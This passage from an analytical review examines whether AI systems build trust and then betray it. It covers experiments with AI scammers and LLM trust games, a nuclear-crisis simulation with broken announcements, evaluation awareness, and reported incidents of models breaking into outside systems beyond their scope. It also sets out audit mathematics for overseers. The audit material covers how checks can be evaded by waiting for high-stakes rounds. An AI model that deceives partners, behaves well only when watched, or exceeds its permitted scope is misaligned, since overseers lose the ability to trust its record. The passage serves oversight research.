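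Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported significantly more trust overall in the AI partner than in the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and less clear for how reliable they thought the partner was (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, and 46% installed the app it suggested, while 18% installed the app the human partner suggested.

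With 22 participants, those percentages mean that about ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't report a test of it. Each participant received both requests, so the right test uses only those who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the split is six to none, and one that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, which would happen about 18% of the time. The gap in compliance is therefore weaker evidence than the gap in trust.

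The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, using a different pretext, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training and took part during their ordinary working day, so professional scammers might do better. The AI's availability may explain some of its success, but an AI used in a real scam would have that advantage too.

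Nobody in this experiment lost anything, so it tests only whether a language model can win trust and get a small favour in return. We don't know how many participants would have sent the AI money. They were mostly from a university community and may have been harder to fool than typical victims, but unlike those victims, they had agreed to talk to both partners every day.

Several participants suspected that their AI partner wasn't human, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It also suggests that the participants had seen useful clues but needed a reason to take them seriously. A warning at the start might have given them that reason, though it is much easier to pick the AI out of two partners than to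 decide whether a single partner is an AI.

Automatic filters did no better than the unwarned participants. The researchers generated 250 week-long conversations that covered only the befriending stages of a scam, and ran three commercial filters on them. Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the befriending conversations, and even those were false alarms. The other two filters flagged 19% and 2%, also for irrelevant reasons, such as misclassifying affectionate teasing as harassment. The filters checked each message separately, and the individual messages a scammer sends while befriending someone look like ordinary friendly messages.

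### Do language models make better investors?

An AI system may also have to decide how much to trust another. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment of Dezfouli and colleagues with four language models as investors. The researchers recorded how each model invested with a random trustee, trained a separate profit-seeking trustee against each model, and compared the results with the earlier human data.

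They also repeated another of the 2020 experiments, in which a program tries to make a player prefer one of two options. The player chooses between them 100 times, and the program must place exactly 25 rewards on each option but can decide when. For example, it can place the other option's rewards when the player is unlikely to choose that option. The table shows how the same kinds of player did in both tasks.

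| Player | Units earned by the profit-seeking trustee | Share of choices that went to the option the program favoured |
|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 377 | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 205 | 94% |
| GPT-4 | Less than the investor earned | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Less than the investor earned | 95% |

Three of the four models lost less to the profit-seeking trustee than people did. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did so by investing little, rarely sending more than half their units even after the best repayments. They were just as reluctant with a trustee trained to be fair, so both sides earned little. People did well with that trustee because they kept sending money. The two models seem to have been cautious with everyone, and there is no sign that they recognized the exploitative trustee.

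Gemini-1.5 came closest to a good defence. It ended with 224 units against the profit-seeking trustee, and would have had 200 if it had never invested. The two players earned 429 units between them, so Gemini-1.5 must have sent about 11.5 units a round and got back about 40% of the tripled amount. An investor profits whenever that share is above a third. Gemini-1.5 sent more after good repayments and less after bad ones, which made it worthwhile for a purely selfish trustee to share.

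The three models that protected their money best in the trust game were the easiest to steer in the second task, because they settled on an option early and seldom tried the other. GPT-3.5 explored more and was harder to steer, but in the trust game it kept investing with a trustee that gave it little back. We can therefore infer little about a model's resistance to one kind of manipulation from its resistance to another. All four models are also several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

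In a similar comparison in *Learning to Lie*, the researchers replayed the trivia games to four language models, which saw each member's record, the answers and the students' discussion, but not the questions. The models divided the influence points themselves. They scored about as well as the students, and the attack significantly lowered every model's score. The two models that reasoned step by step lost the most, mainly because they had done best in the honest rounds and so had more to lose.

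Language models did better when their only task was to watch for an attack. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave models ten rounds from one of these trivia games and asked whether the assistant was adversarial. Half of the samples came from the honest phase. GPT-4.1 and o3 were right 81 to 82% of the time, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models could see the correct answers. If they could, they may only have detected that the assistant had started to get more questions wrong.

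The models classified every assistant as harmless when given a single round. After training on 50 labelled rounds, one model caught every adversarial round but also flagged about 18% of harmless ones. At that rate, an honest assistant would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm in ten rounds, if the errors are independent. Waiting for about three flagged rounds gave the best balance, with 78% accuracy, but also gave a real adversary more time to do damage.

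All of these detections came after the assistant had started to lie. Nothing in the first ten rounds could have exposed it, because it behaved exactly as an honest assistant with the same accuracy would have. The assistant also did not try to fool the observer, and the researchers warn that one trained to do so might succeed.

### What the machines worked out for themselves

These systems differ in how much of the betrayal they had to discover.

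| Study | Goal set by the researchers | Who decided on the early good conduct? | Who decided when to turn? | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Keep as many units as possible | The program | The program | At most $2 |
| Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues | Lower the team's score | The researchers | The researchers chose round eleven, and the program chose when to lie after that | Points in a trivia game |
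| Gressel and colleagues | Win trust, then obtain a favour | The researchers, through a seven-day plan | The researchers chose the last day | Nothing, since the app was harmless |

The oldest and simplest system did the most on its own. Its goal was to make money from a relationship, which is common among people and companies, and its early generosity followed from how investors responded to repayments. A developer who rewarded a system for long-run profit from its users could get the same pattern without intending it. However, the pattern was easy to learn in this game, which had ten rounds with a known end, five possible repayments, and as many simulated investors as the program needed for practice.

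The language model in the messaging study did not need such practice to be pleasant to talk to, but it had a plan to follow and a request to make on a set day. To show that a system would exploit trust without being asked to, an experimenter would have to leave out both the plan and any reward for betrayal, then test whether the system behaved differently when the stakes rose.

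## Do language models build trust before they defect when nobody trains them to?

Neither of the two experiments closest to this question found a language model behaving well early on in order to profit from a later betrayal. In both, some models announced one move and made another, and one model that had long shown restraint abandoned it as a deadline approached. These models had only their general training, a prompt and some record of the game so far, whereas the program that learned to exploit investors in the ten-round game had practised on simulated people for that purpose.

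### A nuclear crisis with announcements

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its own move and then chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The more aggressive side gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

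Payne scored each move, with all-out conventional war at 100, a limited nuclear strike at 450 and strategic nuclear war at 1000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the moves. Each model could see what its rival had announced and done over the last five turns, and kept a longer record of the rival's worst breaches.

Each side had to decide how far to believe the other's announcements, like the receivers in the key-round experiment. But this isn't a trust game in the strict sense, because one side's gain was always the other's loss. The table compares Claude's moves with what it had announced.

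| Score of Claude's move | Matched the announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy in which Claude built credibility by being reliable when little was at stake, then used that credibility once the crisis turned nuclear. Sobel's model similarly predicts that an enemy will tell the truth until the stake is large.

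The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because part of the drop from 84% to 27% may come from how the scale spaces the moves. In the overall results, a move matches an announcement if their scores are within 50 points of each other. Conventional moves are mostly 10 points apart, so if the same rule applies to this table, a model that announced artillery exchanges at the border and then began an all-out conventional war would still count as matching its announcement. Most of the nuclear moves in the lower two rows are at least 100 points apart, so even a one-step difference would usually count as a mismatch.

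The table also appears to sort turns by the move Claude made rather than the one it announced. A model that picked both at random would show a similar pattern, because its most aggressive moves would usually exceed the ones it announced. The table also includes few aggressive moves. Claude exceeded its announcements 18% of the time overall, which implies that about three-quarters of its moves were in the lowest group and roughly 45 were in the other two combined.

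In the passage that Payne presents as Claude acknowledging the strategy, Claude is explaining why its move is more aggressive than the one it expects from its rival. The rules required every model to give this explanation. Claude doesn't mention its announcement or its earlier honesty there. The passage seems to come from turn 40, which the models knew was the last one possible. Claude had announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), but instead threatened its rival's cities (850). This is a large breach at the end of a game, but Claude gave its desperate military position as the reason.

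Rivals rated Claude's recent announcements highly credible 51% of the time and not credible only 8% of the time, even though they could see its recent breaches. A rival using coarse reasoning would make this mistake, since relying on Claude's average rate of 72% would lead it to trust Claude too much when the moves became most dangerous.

### The strike on turn 19

In one scenario, the models were told that the game would end after 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. The prompt added that defeat would destroy the country's political system and that in such a case "all options must be considered". Against Gemini, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns announcing aggressive moves but making milder ones, which Payne describes as a pattern of restraint, and then attacked.

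| Turn | Announced | Chosen | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

The last row includes an accident. In the simulation, every nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only that model learned that this was unintended. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets. An accident escalated the strikes by the maximum three steps to strategic nuclear war, an attack on the rival's capital and population centres.

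GPT-5.2 chose exactly the nuclear attack it had announced, but the accident rule turned it into an attack on cities. Gemini had wrongly predicted all-out conventional war, reasoning that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it said.

It's doubtful that GPT-5.2 held back in order to attack later. On turn 19, it wrote that it was losing territory and that this turn "must set conditions for Turn 20". None of the earlier reasoning that Payne quotes describes saving an attack for the end, and Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 intended to exploit its reputation.

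The games without a short deadline are evidence that GPT-5.2 did not plan to betray the trust it built. It was restrained in those games too, and although it knew that play would stop at turn 40, it never took advantage of its reputation and lost all four games against other models. In games with a short deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median score of its most aggressive move in a game rose from 175 to 900. A player who used restraint to set up a betrayal would presumably have attacked late in both kinds of game. GPT-5.2 seems instead to have been restrained until the deadline made losing certain, and then attacked because its incentives had changed.

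Even that conclusion is tentative, because the scenarios with short deadlines also had different storylines, some of them about national survival. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

### Private plans and public promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked models for their plans directly. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier announcements, and then chose an action. The researchers call a broken announcement premeditated if the private plan already differed from it. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ran each combination of game and model 20 times.

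One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead, compared with $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, so each diner is tempted to promise to order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

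When all five players were copies of GPT-5.2, they broke 97% of their announcements in this game, and nearly every breach appeared in their private plans. Planned breaches were common in the other games too. Some players broke their word in 17 of the 18 combinations of game and model, and most of the breaches were premeditated in 13 of those 17. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody suffers unless someone gives up a small reward. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were premeditated.

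A broken announcement isn't always a betrayal. Llama broke 98% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off. The private plans also covered only the current round, so they show that a model planned to break its word in that round, but not that it had kept its word earlier to gain more by breaking it later.

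### Why the first round was often the worst

If the models had been building trust to exploit it, they should have kept their early announcements and broken later ones. In nine of the 18 combinations, players broke more announcements in the first round than in any other. The table gives the share of announcements that players broke in seven combinations, including two that didn't follow this pattern.

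| Game and model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| Public goods, Claude | 100% | 17% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Diner's dilemma, Claude | 100% | 6% | 22% | 28% | 21% |
| Shared fishing lake, Claude | 95% | 76% | 48% | 38% | 41% |
| Joint project that depends on the least effort, Llama | 72% | 52% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
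| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 94% | 92% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% | 33% |

The prompts may explain why this looks like the reverse of building a reputation. They never stated the number of rounds, and in round one they didn't mention that the game would be repeated. As far as a model could tell, it was playing a single game, where a self-interested player would also break its promises because it had no reason to protect a reputation.

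From round two, each player's prompt included its own assessments of how the others had behaved. Broken promises fell, which could be because models inferred from these assessments that their conduct might matter later, or because they learned that nobody believed the promises.

The prompts didn't tell the models that round ten was the last, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would betray a partner in a round they knew was final, as many people do. Broken announcements rose between rounds nine and ten in only four of the 18 combinations, and never by more than four percentage points.

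Players whose announcements became more honest did not always treat each other better. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the five players share it equally, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. By round ten, GPT-5.2 broke only 5% of its announcements, but its average payoff of 5.03 implies that players contributed almost nothing and had come to announce honestly that they would keep their tokens. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies a contribution of about two tokens each, so some of its players began to cooperate.

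Exploitation was clearest in groups that mixed different models, and it began immediately. When one Llama player announced first in a diner's dilemma with four Claude players, it averaged 2 cents a round while the Claude players averaged $2.62. Llama tended to treat the announcements as binding, and the others didn't. The gap appeared in round one and lasted through round ten, so the Claude players hadn't needed to build trust first.

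Other experiments also found that models respond to how their partners treat them. According to Shi and colleagues, *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* by Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience with a partner. This is harsher than tit-for-tat, but the model was retaliating rather than exploiting its partner. Shi and colleagues also cite Tewolde and colleagues (2026), who found that models' cooperation in repeated games deteriorates when their partners keep changing.

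### What a good record earns from other models

Some systems now have language models check each other's work, which puts a model in the position of the investor. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested how models behave in that position using a four-player escape game. Each player knows one part of a password and can either rely on teammates for the other parts or pay a coin to check one. Submitting a wrong password is fatal, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates a player at random. Three players were copies of the same model, and the fourth followed a script that controlled when it was right.

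Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with copies that didn't. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by about 60 to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, and its teams lost in every scenario with failures, mostly because nobody submitted a password in time.

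When the teammate was reliable for three games and then failed twice, Opus went back up to 2.5 checks a game. The timing of failures also affected checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate after two failures in a row early in the series, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart.

These models give a potential betrayer a reason to behave well first, since a good record reduces scrutiny. The results for Sonnet also suggest that a betrayer would do better to space out its betrayals. But the scripted teammate didn't choose its errors or gain anything from them, and each condition had only five to ten runs. The models might react differently to a teammate they believed was cheating.

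### Good behaviour under observation

Even without announcements or a known last round, a deployed model can act like a strategic trustee just by behaving better when somebody is checking. This is because a good record in tests may earn it access to work that nobody checks.

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

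GPT-6 Astra also did very well in a conduct test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

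The improvement could be real, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The 41.1% doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra behaved well *because* it recognized a test, since a model can notice that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would have.

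Even if a model behaved well only when watched, that would not show that it was planning ahead. In the running example, a strategic trustee honours trust for 0.6 rather than betraying it for 1 because of what it expects to earn in later rounds. Suppose instead that a grader adds 0.5 whenever it sees the trustee honour trust. Honouring trust while watched then earns 1.1 in that round, more than the 1 for betrayal. A trustee that considered only the current round would therefore honour trust when the grader was watching and betray it otherwise.

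A trustee that plans ahead and one that cares only about its current grade could have identical records under observation. But only the planner has a reason to behave well in small unwatched tasks, in case someone later discovers a betrayal and withdraws its access. The planner might also accept a lower grade now in exchange for more access later, which the grade-seeker would never do.

Training can produce such grade-seeking. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a grader's scores may learn to do what its developers wanted the grader to reward, or it may learn to aim for high scores from the grader. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart.

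Højmark and colleagues test whether a model follows its grader's wishes or its user's by giving it conflicting beliefs about them, for example that the grader wants one style of code and the user another. They train the model further on invented documents that present these beliefs as facts. The beliefs need to conflict because a model that learned only which style its grader prefers might use that style to please the grader, or because it inferred that users want the same thing.

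Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This is better evidence about motive than a clean test record, because the beliefs come from earlier training rather than from clues in the test. But siding with a grader over a user isn't the same as betraying an overseer when a large opportunity arises, and models that go through safety training may behave differently.

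### Capability, tendency and intention

The models tested have most of the abilities that a planned betrayal requires. They can privately plan something different from what they announce and carry it out, take account of an approaching deadline, and judge a partner by its record. In an earlier study of prisoners' dilemmas that Payne recounts, models also reasoned about how long the game might last. The experiments haven't shown a model combining these abilities by giving something up in early rounds to gain more from a later betrayal. Many of the models were a generation or more behind GPT-6 Astra, so this is weak evidence that current models couldn't do it.

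In these studies, how often models deceived depended heavily on the situation. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 62% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma but none in a game where players' interests were more closely aligned. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. They prompted every model to maximize its own outcome, and Payne cast the models as leaders in a crisis that rewarded aggression. Both set-ups make deception more likely than it would be in, say, ordinary office work.

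Models repeatedly behaved differently when their incentives changed. GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint when a deadline approached, and several models kept more of their promises once they could detect that a game was repeated. Bohnet and Huck's trustees also honoured trust much less often when a good reputation stopped being useful. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that behaved well under one set of incentives will do so under another, whether or not it planned to change.

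There is even less evidence that models intend to exploit trust later. The best evidence would be a plan that a model formed early, while it was still behaving well, and neither Payne nor Shi and colleagues report one. But the prompts asked models about the current round or turn, so a longer plan could easily have gone unrecorded. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice. Such evidence may become harder to get, because according to Forkast, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although its actions are easier to monitor.

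## How could overseers audit a record of good behaviour?

An overseer can run many copies of an AI system, put each in the same situation, and erase its memory between trials. An investor in a laboratory trust game meets only one trustee and can't replay a round to see what the trustee would have done with a larger stake.

Repeating a situation can reveal conduct that a single run would probably miss. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, and that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, about 21%, the institute would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in a single run, and a 31% chance in five runs. One clean run of a situation is therefore weak evidence about the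 next, even if the model isn't building trust in order to betray it.

Controlling memory matters because a copy that remembers nothing can't know how much trust earlier copies have earned. It can behave like a strategic trustee only by responding to its current situation, for example by behaving well when the stakes are low and betraying trust when they are high. The overseer can therefore skip the honest phase and show a fresh copy the tempting situation first.

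Many overseers can also read what a system writes before it acts. Developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raw reasoning and non-public information about monitoring for its pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This evidence is weaker if training has rewarded reasoning that looks good. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its models' reasoning had been heavily exposed to grading.

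An overseer, however, lacks most of the information that experimenters give their participants. Camerer and Weigelt's lenders knew that a third of borrowers preferred to repay, and they knew what the others would gain by defaulting. Nobody can tell an overseer what share of AI systems is strategic, what a given system would gain from a betrayal, or whether it cares about being used again. The calculations below rely on guesses for these values, so their results are only as accurate as those guesses.

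### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an overseer initially believes there is a 10% chance that a system is strategic, and that an honest system never betrays. The system then completes 1,000 small tasks without a fault. If a strategic system would also have completed them all to gain trust for something larger, the chance is still 10% under Bayes' rule.

Good conduct is evidence only to the extent that a strategic system would have behaved differently. Let *a* be the starting chance that the system is strategic, and *b* the chance that a strategic system would betray in any one check. After *n* clean checks, the chance that it is strategic is

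*a*(1 − *b*)ⁿ / (*a*(1 − *b*)ⁿ + 1 − *a*).

Suppose an overseer runs five high-stakes checks, and a strategic system would betray in each one half the time. Such a system has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five, so a clean result lowers the probability that the system is strategic from 10% to about 0.35%. If a strategic system recognises four in five checks and behaves well in those, its chance of betraying in any one check drops from 50% to 10%, and five clean checks lower the probability that it is strategic only from 10% to about 6%.

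| Clean record | Chance that a strategic system fails each item | Chance that the system is strategic afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| 1,000 small tasks | 0% | 10% |
| 5 high-stakes checks, none recognised | 50% | 0.35% |
| 5 high-stakes checks, four in five recognised | 10% | 6.2% |
| 33 high-stakes checks, four in five recognised | 10% | 0.34% |

So recognition makes each check much less informative, but an overseer could in principle compensate by running 33 checks instead of five. Extra checks don't help if the system recognises every check, and the experiments on evaluation awareness suggest that overseers can't rule this out.

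The formula also assumes that each check gives a strategic system a new, independent chance to betray. If "half the time" instead means that half of all strategic systems would betray in every such check and the other half in none, passing the first check lowers the 10% to 5.3%, and passing a thousand more of the same kind would lower it no further. This is a real danger with many copies of one model. An overseer who reruns the same scenario learns a lot about that scenario and perhaps nothing about the one in which the system would betray, so varying the checks is better than repeating them.

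A failed check can be far more informative than a clean one. If an honest system makes a mistake that looks like betrayal in 1% of checks, and a strategic one betrays in 50%, a single failure raises the chance that the system is strategic from 10% to 85%.

### Zero failures and the 3/n bound

Overseers who don't want to guess at types can ask a simpler question, namely how often the system might be failing given that it hasn't failed yet. If each task has a chance *f* of going wrong, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest *f* that would still produce such a record 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

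3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean tasks, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such tasks go wrong. This upper bound is three divided by the number of clean tasks, an approximation that is poor for short records. After five clean tasks, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

This bound is consistent with the 10% above. A strategic system that is waiting for a large opportunity has a failure rate near zero in small tasks, so the bound is correct for those tasks, but it shouldn't be applied to other kinds. If only ten of the 1,000 tasks gave the system access to anything valuable, the bound for valuable tasks comes from those ten, and is 26%.

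To get an upper bound below 0.1% on the rate of bad behaviour in a rare kind of task, an overseer would need about 3,000 clean examples of that task. If the opportunity comes up once a month, collecting them would take 250 years, so the overseer has to imitate the opportunity and hope that the system can't tell the imitation from a real one.

Even a low failure rate can produce many failures in a widely used system. At a rate of 0.3%, a system that handles 100,000 tasks a day would fail on 300 of them.

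The bound also covers only the failures that somebody noticed. If the overseer catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a record that looked cleaner than it was. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

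The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but by the same arithmetic, the search could still be missing up to about half of all such cases. The four may also have been unusually alike, since they all came from evaluations built by one partner.

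### How often to check

An overseer who can't examine everything can check at random and make betrayal too risky. Let *G* be the extra gain from a betrayal that nobody catches, and *V* everything the trustee loses if a check catches it in time. With checks at a rate *p*, betrayal doesn't pay if (1 − *p*)*G* is no more than *pV*, which means that

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *V*).

In the running example, a trustee earns 0.6 for honouring trust and 1 for betraying it. Suppose nine more rounds follow, and it could earn 0.6 in each. Then *G* is 0.4, *V* is 6 (0.6 from the current round plus 5.4 from the later ones), and checking about 6% of rounds is enough to deter betrayal.

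This formula assumes that a check stops the betrayal before the trustee collects. If the overseer finds out only afterwards, the trustee keeps its gain and loses only the value of later rounds, so the required rate is *G* divided by that value.

| Situation | Rate needed if a check stops the betrayal | Rate needed if a check only reveals it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stake, nine rounds to follow | 6% | 7% |
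| Stake ten times as large, nine ordinary rounds to follow | 26% | 74% |
| Ordinary stake, last round | 40% | No rate is enough |
| Stake ten times as large, last round | 40% | No rate is enough |

A patient trustee defeats a fixed audit rate by waiting for a round with a large stake. Checking 10% of all rounds deters betrayal in ordinary rounds but not in that one, so overseers should concentrate their checks where the stake is large or few rounds remain. They also need to check more often if reviewers miss some betrayals. If reviewers notice only half of the betrayals they look at, every figure in the table doubles, and 74% becomes 148%, which is impossible.

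For an AI system, *V* is the least certain quantity. Very rare checks might deter a system that cared about the future of all its copies, because it could lose a great deal from one exposed betrayal. If each copy cared only about its present task, the threat of losing future trust would not deter it.

In Tergiman and Villeval's card game, trustees who kept the same partner mostly avoided lies that a card could expose but often told undetectable ones. The lies differed in size as well as in risk, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of deterrence. Still, checking one part of a trustee's work may likewise shift betrayal to a part that nobody checks.

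Checking also costs money, which gives a strategic trustee another way to win. Suppose a check costs $20 and would prevent a $10,000 loss if there were a betrayal. The check is worth the money only if the chance of betrayal is at least 0.2%. After 1,500 clean tasks, the 3/*n* bound has fallen to 0.2%, and a cost-conscious overseer will be tempted to stop checking. Most of the language models in Chen's escape game similarly cut their checks sharply once a teammate had been right for a while.

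Auditing can be modelled as an inspection game, in which the trustee decides whether to betray and the overseer decides whether to check. If the overseer decides each time whether a check is worthwhile, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The trustee would never betray if it were always checked, so checking would be a waste, but it would always betray if it were never checked. In equilibrium, the trustee betrays just often enough to make the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking, which here is 0.2% of the time. A harsher penalty doesn't lower this rate, but it does allow the overseer to check less often.

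An overseer escapes the trap by fixing the rate of checks in advance and keeping to it even when they repeatedly find nothing. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, trustees mostly behaved well although few investors paid to see their records, so fairly infrequent checks may work if they are unpredictable.

### Leaving the end unannounced

If nobody announces a last round, a trustee cannot reason backwards from it. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *c* of another, and that a trustee caught betraying is never trusted again. In the running example, honouring trust at an ordinary stake is worthwhile if *c* is at least 40%. At a stake ten times as large, followed by ordinary rounds, it is worthwhile only if *c* is at least 87%. Hiding the end removes betrayal motivated by the game being about to finish, but a trustee may still wait for a high-stakes round to betray.

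In laboratory experiments, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke found that uncertainty about when the game would end prolonged cooperation, but Normann and Wallace found no such effect. People may guess when the game will end and act on that guess.

A trustee can also look for signs that the game will soon end. Companies announce when they will retire a model, so a system that reads the news or its own documentation might learn the date. A copy that keeps no memory between tasks may also treat the end of a single task as the end of the game.

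Overseers can tell a fresh copy of the system that it is doing its last task before retirement and see whether its conduct changes. In Bohnet and Huck's experiment, trustees honoured trust about half as often once a good reputation stopped being useful. Overseers would look for the same drop, which the test can reveal only if the system believes what it is told.

### Raising stakes in steps

Another common safeguard is to start small and extend more trust after each success, as lenders to very poor borrowers often do. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested this in the laboratory by comparing two games. The investor could choose no, low, medium or high trust in one game, but only no trust or high trust in the other. Neither game had a fixed last round. Some trustees were computer programs, and their share and the payoffs varied between versions.

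The table gives the payoffs in the basic version. An investor who refuses to trust gets 24 points and the trustee gets 15.

| Level of trust | Investor and trustee if the trustee returns | Investor and trustee if the trustee defaults | Chance of return at which the investor breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 | 33% |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 | 38% |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 | 43% |

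The break-even chances are fairly similar at low and high trust, but compared with refusing, the investor loses 4 points from a default at low trust and 24 from one at high trust.

The level of trust a strategic trustee reaches before defaulting depends on its patience. Suppose the investor moves up one level after each return and permanently stops trusting after a default. The trustee then gets 15 points in every round after it defaults.

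 With these payoffs, the trustee's discount factor decides where it defaults:

| Discount factor | Where the trustee defaults | Investor's loss compared with refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Low trust | 4 |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | Medium trust | 12 |
| 0.55 to 0.58 | High trust | 24 |
| Above 0.58 | Never | None |

Without the medium step, every trustee with a discount factor between 0.31 and 0.58 would pass the low step and default at the top. Adding the step makes most of them default earlier because the next level isn't attractive enough to wait for, and this halves the loss from their default.

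Kartal and colleagues sorted most of the investors' behaviour into six categories, and the largest matched the predicted strategy of starting with low trust and moving up. Investors who followed it also earned more than those who didn't. But the two players' combined earnings were higher with steps in only one of the four pairs of games, the one in which some programs always defaulted and trust brought the investor a fairly low return. In the other three, most investors were willing to start with high trust anyway, so the steps either made no difference to combined earnings or reduced them.

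An overseer who thinks 90% of systems are honest would face the same loss from starting with low trust. With the payoffs above, and strategic trustees who default at once, high trust in the first round earns the investor 50.4 points on average and low trust earns 30.8. Starting low would be better in that round only if a default under high trust left the investor more than 196 points in debt. With AI systems, the harm from the worst betrayals could well be that large compared with the gain from honest behaviour, which is the reason to raise trust in steps.

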